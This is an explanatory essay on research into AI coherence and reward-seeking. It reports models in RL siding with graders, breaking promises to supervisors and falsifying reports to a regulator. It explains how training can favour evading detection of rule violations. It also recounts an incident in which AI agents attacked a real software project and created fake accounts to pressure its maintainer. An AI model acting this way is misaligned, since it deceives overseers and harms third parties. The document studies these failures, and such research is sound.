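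Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also repaired software. The models usually attempted each question or repair at least 30 times, and their errors were less consistent on those that took them more reasoning or more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt.

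Hard questions take longer, so difficulty probably explains part of this pattern. But the pattern also appeared among repeated attempts at the same question. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size on consistency depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they apparently learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move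 towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the idea that models become unified simply by becoming more capable, but their measure of incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can't identify goals. A model that lacks a skill fails the same unit test every time, and all of that error is bias even though no goal caused it. A model that deliberately sabotaged one repair in ten, to avoid attention, would have an error of 0.10, of which 0.09 would be variance, so nine tenths of the error would count as incoherence. A model with a hidden goal would also have little reason to get a chemistry question wrong.

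Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance but not bias. An agent can't do the same with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Soares would agree, since he expects the systems that finish long projects to be the ones that keep correcting their course, though his claim is about systems that succeed, whereas these results are about failures.

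The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training rewarded the right thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would do the wrong thing more reliably.

### Siding with the grader

In RL, the grader's scores don't always match what the developers want, and a model might learn to pursue high scores instead. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by steering in circles, though it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may avoid cheating on a unit test only because it expects the grader to detect it.

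As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that wants to help them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks.
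2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

The documents described what the grader and the users liked but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. They also got no reward for either style. As in the experiment with the mice, the researchers changed what an action was worth and checked whether behaviour changed too.

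They applied the method to four stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. When the grader disagreed with users, with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law, later versions sided more with the grader, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. This shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two. When the disagreement didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

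The researchers then replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete the task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
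| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader in a second test that gave it an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

This is the best evidence here that something carries over between tasks, because the same sensitivity to the grader affected both quotation marks and promises. It also grew when other researchers trained models to cheat. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

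Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model might think about graders when a task resembles its RL training, but in ordinary chat rely on heuristics about what satisfies users. Their method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or, as a schemer would, as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

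RL also doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may depend on the amount or kind of RL.

### How varied training could favour one strategy

One might expect a model that trains on 40 kinds of task to end up with 40 sets of habits. A simple calculation suggests that it could end up with one strategy instead. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of attempts in GRPO strengthens a behaviour by

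c × π × A

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is how much better than the rest of their group those attempts score, and c is a constant of the training method. A behaviour therefore spreads faster if it is already common and if it pays.

Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, such as adding long comments to code or citing many sources in a report, and each habit works only on its own kind. The model uses each habit in 20 per cent of attempts at the relevant task. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it, which it uses in 2 per cent of attempts at every kind of task. The habits and the general strategy raise the score equally, and practising the general strategy on one kind of task strengthens it on all the others.

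With one kind of task, every batch strengthens the local habit ten times as much as the general strategy. If the same number of batches is spread over five kinds of task, each habit gets practice in only a fifth of them, while the general strategy still gets practice in all of them, so each habit's lead shrinks to two to one. With ten kinds of task, the general strategy and each habit grow equally fast. With 40, the general strategy grows four times as fast as any of the habits.

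If the general strategy had started at 1 per cent instead of 2, it would have needed 20 kinds of task instead of ten to keep up. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about a more detailed toy model, describes a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win, and the boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

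*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a general framework for such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, developers who add more kinds of task to improve general competence may also make a model's behaviour more uniform. This would support Ruthenis's claim, made in reply to shard theory, that training tends to replace many context-specific influences with a single drive.

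The calculation depends on its assumptions. Practice at pleasing a grader of computer code may not make a model better at pleasing a grader of essays. Thinking about the grader also uses tokens, which favours habits when tokens are limited. If the habits succeed almost every time, A falls towards zero and the general strategy stops spreading. A model that can easily tell its tasks apart may also learn which habit to use for each task.

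Experiments support the idea that RL spreads whatever tends to accompany success. The Beam researchers compared predicted with actual changes in behaviour across 318 training runs, and found that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage in reward together predicted its growth better than frequency alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes similar work on features inside a network during 20 steps of RL on school mathematics. Features tended to increase if they had initially accompanied right answers and to decrease if they had accompanied wrong ones. In principle, a trait that occurs in successful attempts can spread this way even if it contributes nothing to them.

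A model can also use a strategy on every task without that strategy being a goal. Checking one's work and reading the instructions twice, for example, help on almost every task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result, even one as small as closing a bracket in a line of code. According to the post, having such motivations doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal.

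Reward-seeking is closer to a goal, because it means choosing actions by their expected result. But a model that seeks high scores from its current grader will aim for tidy code in one task and polite letters in the next. To be a unified consequentialist, it would have to treat all those rewards as parts of one total. It might then accept a low score now for higher scores in later tasks, or try to stop people from replacing a lenient grader. The experiments on o3 didn't test for either behavior.

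### Calling an act harmful and doing it

In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The test gave them access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

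AISI's researchers replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October. The model attacked no less often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that this would be harmful.

One explanation is that the model has no single set of goals. It learned to judge actions from questions about right and wrong, and to carry out cyberattacks from tasks that rewarded success, but nothing in those tasks triggers what it learned from the questions. Shard theory would predict this. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, discusses a similar incident involving the company Hugging Face and argues that a model that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect safety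 rules only during safety training.

The opposite explanation is that one goal produces both the answer and the attack. A model whose goal is high scores will call the attack harmful when asked for a judgement, because graders reward that answer, and will carry out the attack when the task rewards success. It can identify the attack as harmful, but the harm doesn't affect its decision.

Baum's analysis of incentives also shows how training could produce a model like this. Suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a mission and loses 2 for getting caught breaking a safety rule. A model that obeys the rules completes 30 per cent of its missions and earns 0.3 points on average. One that breaks them completes 90 per cent and gets caught a fifth of the time, so it averages 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and training will favour breaking the rules. If further practice reduces the chance of getting caught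 to one in 20, the average rises to 0.8. Baum argues that a model trained in this way can come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get round, rather than as evidence of what people want.

A less dramatic explanation is that the model may not have believed the target was real, whatever the researchers told it. Or it may have focused on the task without considering whether the attack was harmful, much as a driver who condemns speeding may speed when late for a train. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubted that models with coherent long-term schemes caused recent incidents. Schoen thinks current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval, but warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave in exactly the same way.

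Researchers could ask the model for its judgement during the task, just before the attack. If the two responses are separate habits, the question might trigger the cautious one and stop the attack. A model that pursued success above all would be more likely to attack anyway, or to argue that this attack was an exception. But it might stop if it took the question as a sign that someone was grading its restraint. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.
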